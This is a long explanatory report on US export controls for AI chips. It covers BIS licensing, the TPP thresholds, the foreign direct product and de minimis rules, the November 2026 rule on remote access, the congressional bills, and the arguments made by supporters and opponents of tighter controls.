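# Objections to tighter export controls on AI chips, and how far the reach of licensing answers them

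## What chip export controls are and what is being tightened

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get government permission before sending certain processors to certain buyers abroad. The United States introduced the main set in October 2022, mainly targeting China, and has rewritten it several times since. The official aim is to keep China's armed forces and intelligence services from getting the computing power behind the most capable AI systems. The rules apply far outside the United States because almost every advanced chip depends on American designs, software or machines at some point in production. In December 2026, Congress was close to writing some of these rules into statute and adding new ones.

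### Accelerators and the companies behind them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend. Those calculations consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary central processor performs a few.

Training a large AI model takes many chips. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. A single Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, which is typical for large training runs, would need roughly 3,000 years to do that many. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s and finished in months. Developers have since built clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, and they need still more to answer users' requests once a model is on sale. The number of AI chips a country can buy,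 make or rent therefore limits how many large models its companies can train and how many customers they can serve.

Producing that stock takes a long chain of suppliers, most of them in the United States and a handful of its allies and partners.

| Stage | What it contributes | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The circuit plan of the accelerator | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) |
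| Design software | Programs for laying out and checking billions of transistors | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (Germany and US) |
| Chipmaking tools | Lithography machines that print patterns on silicon, and machines for etching, deposition and inspection | ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan); Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US) |
| Foundries | Manufacture of chips to another company's design | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) |
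| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacked memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| Packaging | Joining processor and memory on a common base | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) |
| Servers | Assembly of accelerators into working computers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) |
| Data centres | Power, cooling and networks, often for rent to others | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle (US); Alibaba (China); many smaller operators |

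Some of these stages depend on very few companies. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. TSMC manufactures the leading accelerators of both Nvidia and AMD. Three firms make nearly all the world's HBM, and an accelerator without it runs far below its potential because the processor sits idle until data arrives.

The data-centre end of the supply chain is much more open, because any operator with land, electricity and capital can enter. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes billions of dollars that American and Chinese technology companies have pledged to invest in the region, partly because it professes neutrality. China also has its own companies at every stage, including the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker CXMT.

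### Licences and who grants them

A licence requirement bars anyone from exporting, re-exporting or transferring an item without government permission. Re-exporting means shipping the item from one foreign country to another, and transferring means handing it over to someone else within the same foreign country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for companies from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists four factors that generally determine whether a shipment needs a licence: the item's technical classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. The foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to goods made abroad with American technology, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and that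 never pass through the United States.

The exporter applies to BIS for a license. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review the application too, and if they disagree with BIS, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy. A department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials and, in the end, to the president.

BIS publishes a policy on how it reviews licence applications for each kind of item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows why the case is exceptional. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh the facts against published conditions. A change from one policy to the other can open or close a market even if the list of chips that need a licence stays the same.

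In January 2026 BIS made such a change for a narrow range of older accelerators bound for China. According to Morrison Foerster, the conditions include customer screening, independent testing in the United States and proof that the shipments will not cause shortages for American buyers. They also restrict whom the Chinese buyer may allow to use the chips remotely.

Whether a chip export needs a licence depends on both the chip and its destination. Country Group D:5 is the BIS list of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also depends on where the company receiving the chip is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence where a Malaysian firm next door might not.

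### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates accelerators by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation is one multiplication plus one addition, and the factor of 2 counts these separately, as manufacturers' data sheets do. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result.

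Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, but its TPP is the same. The formula includes the bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's rating by choosing a different precision.

A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under the licence requirement for China. The H200's TPP is more than three times that, and the TPP of Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, is about 36,000. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second measure, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips, each under the limit. The H200 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4.

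### From October 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: BIS began to require licences for exports to China of the strongest accelerators and of the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips that fell just outside the limits.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed and adopted TPP and performance density, which caught both chips. It also extended the requirement to some forty further countries.
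- December 2024: BIS added HBM and more chipmaking tools to the controls. It put about 140 more companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence even for many ordinary American goods.
- January to May 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, and the Trump administration rescinded it.
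- April to July 2025: The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then agreed to grant licences.
- December 2025 to January 2026: President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy some chips, the H200 among them, and BIS moved those chips to case-by-case review. A 25 per cent tariff on the same chips followed a day after the BIS rule.
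- November 2026: BIS issued a further rule, the latest regulatory step in the tightening.
- December 2026: Congressional leaders attached three export-control bills to the annual defence bill.

### What Congress would add

A statute would change the content of the controls and also make them harder to reverse, because only Congress can repeal an act, while BIS can withdraw a regulation within months, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, identifies the three bills as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking tools.

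The AI Overwatch Act has the widest reach over the chips themselves. Representative Brian Mast and six colleagues introduced the House version (2025) in December 2025. Senator Jim Banks, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the Senate version in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data-centre accelerators into two classes. BIS would have to require an individual licence for every sale of "covered" chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. The Secretary of State could add other D:5 countries. BIS would have to refuse licences to sell "restricted" chips to any of these buyers.

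A chip counts as restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. The H200 falls a little short on both measures, and the B200 is well over. A separate clause lowers the TPP threshold to 4,800 for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not again design a new product to sit just under the limit, as it did with the A800 and H800. The covered class also has a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 exceeds this limit at about 4,000, so it is covered even though its TPP is only about 2,370.

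At least 30 days before approving a licence for a covered chip, BIS would have to send Congress the application and the proposed licence. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not support military, intelligence or surveillance work, and that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the supply test is meant to keep American firms from having to wait behind customers in countries of concern.

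The April text went further in the short run by cancelling existing licences and ordering BIS to refuse all new ones until two weeks after the government delivered a national AI strategy to Congress. It also loosened one control by letting "trusted" American companies send covered chips to most other countries without a licence, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips.

The version in the defence bill is milder than the April text on at least one point. The April text set no end date for the ban on restricted chips, whereas Banks's summary, quoted in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), describes a ban on the most advanced chips that lasts "at least 18 months". Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, says in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld,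 2026) that the ban covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips for the next 18 months. Licences for less advanced chips would need a certificate that the exports will not divert foundry capacity or allow unauthorised remote use. Faisal reports that Congress would have 30 days to block these licences.

The Chip Security Act addresses the diversion of chips that are already abroad. According to Faisal, it would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of the advanced accelerators they have exported or monitor inventories of them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips to China and Hong Kong, some of them relabelled as "adapters", according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia has already taken a partial step towards tracking. Days before the Senate Banking Committee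 questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, it said it would require the smaller cloud companies it supplies outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for government audits.

Tracking chips does not address customers who use them remotely. A company in Shanghai can rent accelerators in a data centre in Johor and use them over the internet. Export law developed to control the movement of goods, and it applies awkwardly to such a service. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS express authority over remote access by foreign persons where the use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It is not one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, but the attached version of the Overwatch Act includes language on remote access that Senator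 Dave McCormick backs. McGuire considers that language stronger because it would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, while the Remote Access Security Act would only give BIS the power to control such access.

None of this was law on 9 December 2026. A senior House Republican had released the bill's text of more than 4,000 pages, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the day before. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within the week. The Senate would then have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

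The House approved an earlier version of the defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, and Democrats in the Senate blocked that chamber's own bill. They objected to the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, and the chip measures have sponsors in both parties. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed before joining the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it an attractive place to add measures that might stall on their own.

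### The objections

Opponents of the tightening make three main objections. The first is that the controls backfire, because cutting Chinese customers off from Nvidia gives Huawei and SMIC a guaranteed market and speeds up the industry the controls are meant to hold back. Part of this is left open in the April text of the Overwatch Act, which orders the government to determine whether China would slow its own chip programme if its companies could buy American chips. The second is that the tightening would harm allies, whose toolmakers would lose sales and whose data centres would need Washington's permission to grow. The third is that production will move elsewhere, as foreign manufacturers remove American parts and technology from their products until those products no longer need an American licence.

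## The case for tightening, from chipmaking tools to rented computing power

Supporters of tighter controls focus on computing power because Washington can do little about China's skilled researchers, cheap electricity and plentiful data. China is short of AI chips, and American and allied companies supply both the best chips and most of the machines that make them. Tarun Chhabra (2025), a National Security Council official under President Biden who now works for the AI company Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI. A draft amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would have Congress declare that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and in the equipment and software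 needed to design and produce them.

### A lead measured in chips

Three estimates put US computing power at between five and about nine times China's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives them 75% and 15% of chips suitable for AI development in 2024, or 5 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at about 9 to 1. These figures come from different years and may not count the same things, so they do not establish a trend.

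Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share can halve even while its output grows, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. The paper says Huawei lags because Chinese foundries have no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and Chinese memory makers cannot yet produce HBM at scale. Supporters want to control chipmaking tools and their servicing as well as chips, because a ban on selling accelerators would lose most of its effect once Chinese foundries could make enough of their own.

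Supporters also expect the lead to grow. Better training methods account for part of the progress in AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in January 2025 how much computing power a skilled team could save. But researchers find such methods by running experiments, which also need accelerators. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, therefore expects a self-reinforcing cycle in which the country with the most computing power also discovers the most about how to use it. Anthropic adds that AI models now do part of the research, so extra accelerators increasingly do work that would otherwise require more researchers.

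Chinese models are close behind American ones, which fits this argument badly. Anthropic itself puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead. If compute matters so much, an advantage of five to one or more should produce a wider gap. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs get American chips anyway, by smuggling them or renting them abroad, and that they use distillation, which means collecting a rival model's answers in bulk and training their own model to imitate them. If the United States and its allies stopped all this, the paper argues, the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months.

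An opponent can read the same small gap as a sign that the controls do not work. The two readings can be tested against each other only once the loopholes close. If smuggling, rental and distillation fell sharply and Chinese models still kept pace, supporters would have been wrong about how much compute matters.

Several of the most prominent advocates of tighter controls work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question because Chinese developers compete with it for customers. RAND and CNAS, which sell no AI models, reach similar conclusions about the value of compute.

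### Using the lead to slow down

Some supporters of tighter controls want American companies to have a large enough lead that they can slow down without being overtaken. A developer with a two-year lead could spend three months on safety tests and still be ahead, while one with a lead of a few weeks may lose its place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in remarks carried by Finviz that cutting off the supply chain "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly".

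In September 2026, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of development, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states as far as they can. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that companies can gain this time without giving up the American lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei's essay also includes requests that Washington not sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and that it act against smuggling and remote access.

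Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, tries to work out what would be lost in a slowdown. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the extra compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of 3.5, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. If the two labs' models were equally capable, the American lab could match its rival's pace with 29% of its compute (1/3.5) and use the other 71% for safety work, security and serving customers.

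Parrack makes a similar calculation for the two countries as a whole. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. China uses half a unit for research, and American labs together match it. The United States then has 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. If four American labs each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 7 units left, 14 times as much as China.

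This argument makes the slowdown depend on export controls. If American labs held back and the controls then failed, Chinese labs would gain chips just when American labs had slowed down, and Parrack treats this as one of the main objections to the plan. A lead also only makes a slowdown possible. No licence requirement obliges an American company to use its lead for safety, and a company could use it to go faster instead. An agreement with Beijing looks distant too. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay a Cold War script.

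### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The supporters' answer to the objections depends on vertical reach, meaning how far a licence requirement binds the stages above and below the chip. The main legal instrument is the foreign direct product rule. For an accelerator from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it works in four steps:

1. **How TSMC made the chip.** The rule can apply if the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as a design program. It can also apply if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself the direct product of such technology or software. One American etching machine on the production line may be enough.
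2. **What the chip can do.** This version of the rule covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that exceed the limits on TPP and performance density.
3. **Where the chip is going.** BIS at first limited this version to certain destinations. It extended the rule to the whole world in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026.
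4. **Whether it needs a licence.** A chip that meets the first three conditions is subject to US export regulations. The exporter then checks whether the destination, buyer or use requires a licence, as it would for a chip made in Texas.

A chip can therefore be under American jurisdiction even when its export requires no licence, as with an H200 shipped from Taiwan to an ordinary customer in Norway. BIS can extend its licence requirements to another country or use without needing a new legal basis for jurisdiction over the chip.

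Other versions of the rule cover named companies. BIS applied one to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. In October 2023 BIS did the same to two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. A foundry anywhere in the world needs a BIS licence to deliver chips it makes for these firms, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

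The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the approach to chipmaking tools that foreign companies build outside the United States. It exempted tools shipped from a group of countries including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. Washington therefore relies largely on allied governments to control exports of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines. The MATCH Act is meant to press those governments to do more.

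### The de minimis rule

The de minimis rule covers foreign products with American parts inside. It frees such a product from US controls if the controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value:

American share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished product

A part counts as controlled if exporting it by itself to the same destination would require a licence. An ordinary American power cable usually does not count.

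Suppose a company outside the United States builds a server worth $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled American parts. Those parts make up 20% of the server's value. Whether US controls apply to the server depends on the threshold for that share.

| Threshold | Where it generally applies | Result for the server |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Most destinations, including China | 20% is below the threshold, so the rule frees the server |
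| 0% | Products or uses for which BIS allows no de minimis level | Any controlled American part is enough, so the server stays under US controls |

A threshold of 10% applies to a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and the server would exceed that as well.

The 25% threshold gives manufacturers a reason to replace some American parts with foreign ones, a practice called designing out. A company whose $1 million server contained $300,000 worth of American parts could avoid the controls by replacing $50,000 worth. Under a 0% threshold, it would have to replace all $300,000 worth. Even then, the foreign direct product rule could still cover the server because of how its chips were made.

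The rule was never much of a loophole for complete AI servers, because the accelerators usually account for most of the price. It matters more for chipmaking tools, in which American components may be a small part of a very expensive machine. In 2024 BIS removed the de minimis allowance for certain foreign tools that contain American chips and are bound for China, but it exempted the same group of allied countries.

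### What foundries and packagers must show

A foundry cannot easily tell where the chips it makes for a customer will end up. In October 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made chips for one customer that matched a part in a Huawei accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with a rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), that applies to foundries and to the companies that package and test chips for others.

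The rule works through a presumption. BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process, roughly the 16-nanometre generation or later, is a controlled accelerator for data centres. The foundry must treat the chip that way unless it can show otherwise, and the January 2025 rule gave it three main routes:

- The designer is on a BIS list of approved companies, or has "authorized" status because of where it is based and what it discloses.
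- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count. Somewhat higher limits apply in later years to chips without HBM.

The transistor count serves as a proxy for performance because a manufacturer can check it without relying on the designer's word. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor, falls under the limit with 19 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

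In November 2026 BIS narrowed these routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects those that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in places for which accelerators need a licence. These designers will find it harder to order an advanced chip from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea without the US government reviewing the order.

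### The November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy there. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still require a licence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap for rentals to a 2009 BIS advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

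The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it, until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence". The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the aim is to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments. It also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

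#### The data-centre licence

BIS applied the new requirement to the chips, not the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer accelerators if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

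The requirement also covers operators that buy chips for other customers and later start serving Chinese ones. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the chips' holder must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS will review applications case by case.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is 12 million divided by the TPP of one chip. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, 15,832, because they differ mainly in memory.

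| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 | 42 |

That is a small cluster by current standards. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B add up to about 253 million TPP, 21 times the threshold, and 757 H100s would need about four years for the same training run. A more efficient model would take much less time. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to train V3, its leading model of December 2024. A cluster of 757 H100s could supply that many hours in about five months. The threshold therefore rules out the largest training runs, but a customer willing to wait several months could stay just below it and train a model that was near the frontier two years ago.

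#### Linked data centres and foreign servers

An operator could try to avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several sites, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one large model across several sites requires such links, but answering users' questions does not, since each question needs only a few chips for a short time. Splitting a contract over unconnected data centres is therefore more useful for running models than for training them.

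The data-centre control has no de minimis level, so the 25% threshold does not apply to it. Suppose the $200,000 of American parts in the earlier example were accelerators. A foreign reseller that knew the server was going to a data centre covered by the rule would need a licence, however small the accelerators' share of the server's value.

#### The 90-day deadline and the recommender exemption

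Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". For an operator with no business in the United States, the most serious penalty may be losing access to the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster note that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, so this part of the rule may end in litigation.

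Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos an online shop or social network shows each user, need no licence because, BIS says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares the ordinary business of Chinese retail and social media companies, but it will be hard to police. ByteDance, for example, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models, and the same accelerators can do both. An operator would have to know which one its customer was running.

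#### Licences for five countries

The other main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there must apply for one. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so the American company would still need the data-centre licence if it rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

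BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system, and it may put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List.

### Where the reach has shrunk

The same rule removed some controls, including the AI Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough accelerators can run the model without repeating the training. The classification covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B required. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as part of a scheme meant to give trusted countries access to the best American models while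 keeping those models from malicious actors. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally deleted the classification in November 2026.

As a result, the standing rules now cover chipmaking tools, AI chips and large-scale rental of those chips, but no longer have a general category for the weights of finished models. American companies guard their best weights for commercial reasons, and BIS can still impose a license requirement on a particular company by letter. A control on weights would also do nothing about distillation, which uses a model's answers rather than its weights.

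The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips is also gone. Exporters can send accelerators to most countries without a licence, unless the buyer's ownership or the data-centre rule triggers a requirement. BIS relaxed its position on China itself in January 2026, when it opened case-by-case review to the H200. In late 2026 the government was tightening control over chips that Chinese companies use abroad, months after becoming more willing to let them buy some of the same chips at home.

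### The argument in five premises

The supporters' case can be stated as five premises:

1. Every competitive accelerator needs at least one input that American or allied law can license.
2. A licence requirement legally attaches to that input, or to the chip and its use.
3. Companies and governments comply.
4. Replacing the input takes China longer than the period that matters.
5. The gains exceed the costs.

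The objections apply to different parts of this list. If the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry, China may replace foreign technology sooner than supporters expect. Manufacturers that remove American technology from their products weaken the claims about inputs and legal reach. The controls also burden allies, whose governments may become less willing to cooperate.

The premise about inputs rests on bottlenecks in the supply chain, above all lithography machines and HBM. Supporters do not deny that Huawei already sells accelerators that SMIC makes in China. They argue that SMIC relies on foreign machines, parts and servicing, and that without better ones it cannot make enough good chips to be "competitive" with Nvidia's output.

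Dependence on an American input gives Washington no leverage if no licence requirement applies. For years Chinese companies rented accelerators that were plainly under American jurisdiction, and BIS's own opinions left them free to do so. Where a requirement does apply, compliance depends partly on how much a company still needs from American suppliers. TSMC gave up Huawei, one of its largest customers, in 2020 because it needed American tools and software more. A small data-centre operator that already has all the chips it wants has less reason to comply.

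The period that matters depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to shift the balance between states. In a 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and called for export controls "now—not later". Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, gave a similar date in their Wall Street Journal article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). If they are roughly right, localisation would make a difference only if China replaced the world's most complex machines within a year or two. A supporter who expects powerful AI that soon can accept that controls speed up China's chip industry and still favour the controls. Someone who expects the decisive period in the 2040s has much more reason to worry about the industry China will have built by then.

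The last premise is the hardest to test because the costs and gains can't be measured in the same units. A toolmaker can count its lost sales, which supporters weigh against the danger of China reaching a new capability first. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before American companies had repaired the flaws. No one has a good way to put a dollar value on that head start, so people who agree on every sales figure can still disagree about whether the controls are worth it.

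## The case against tightening, as its holders make it

Most opponents of tighter controls share the supporters' aim of an American lead in AI. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, agrees in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the government is right to keep these chips out of China's military systems. They disagree with supporters about what happens when Washington refuses a sale. Some opponents expect Huawei to fill the gap, and others worry more about the money American companies lose. European governments object to Washington deciding for them. Several researchers doubt that chips matter as much as supporters believe.

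### Denying chips builds the competitor

Five years ago Nvidia dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, and Chinese developers wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that switched to Huawei had to accept a slower chip and rewrite working code. Opponents argue that the controls removed Nvidia as a competitor and gave Huawei orders it could not have won otherwise. Huawei spends the revenue on research and production capacity, its next chip is better, and more developers write software for it. Eventually Chinese companies may not want Nvidia's chips even if Washington allows their sale.

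Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that restricting chip sales to China strengthens Chinese chipmakers. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he wrote to House members on 1 December that banning all chip sales would push China to ramp up its own industry. On an earnings call in 2025, he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". A Brookings Institution commentary, *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), makes the more modest claim that, although Huawei was already investing in AI, a shortage created by the United States leads it to invest more.

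Castro (2026), of ITIF, puts more weight on uncertainty in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Castro points out that a company planning a data centre needs to know it can buy compatible chips for years. A Chinese buyer who saw Washington reverse itself over Nvidia's H20 in 2025 had reason to invest in Huawei's chips even while Nvidia's were on sale. On this account, relaxing a control does not undo its effect, because buyers remember that Washington can bring it back.

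The main precedent is Huawei. *Backfire*, a longer ITIF study (Balbontin 2025), reports that when BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2019, American firms made up 33 of its 92 top suppliers and accounted for a third of its expenses. BIS then issued a series of 90-day licences and closed the main gaps only in August 2020, so Huawei had well over a year to adjust. In 2023 the company said it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards. It had also lost access to Google's mobile services, and its own operating system, HarmonyOS, now has nearly a billion users. Its share of the world market for telecoms equipment was about two percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2018. Balbontin concludes that Huawei is more innovative than it was before Washington tried to cripple it.

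Supporters of the controls assume that China will take longer to replace foreign inputs than the period that matters. Opponents who make this argument disagree, though they can accept that the controls hurt. Castro concedes that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use less capable technology, but argues that a delay is not worthwhile if China emerges from it as a self-sufficient rival.

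As an alternative, Brookings would let Nvidia and AMD keep selling China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips. These chips have to be good enough to win orders that would otherwise go to Huawei but weak enough to preserve the American lead, so the permitted level would have to rise as Huawei improved. A fixed ceiling like the Overwatch Act's 21,000 TPP would work only until Huawei sold a better chip than the ceiling allowed.

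Nvidia now asks for less than its argument would justify. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that the company will apply the new data-centre licensing rule worldwide and support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers. In November it announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China, although it had the government's approval. Huang has written that national security must set some boundaries and that American companies should compete within them.

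### Lost sales weaken American companies everywhere

A second argument is that losing a large market weakens American chip companies, even if Huawei never catches up. A company spends heavily on designing an advanced chip before it sells any, and it recovers that cost over all the chips it sells. A $10 billion design, for example, would add $10,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of one million, but $8,000 in a run of 1.25 million. A company that loses a large market must charge more, earn less or spend less on the next design. ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive chip companies. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, and Balbontin estimates that American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

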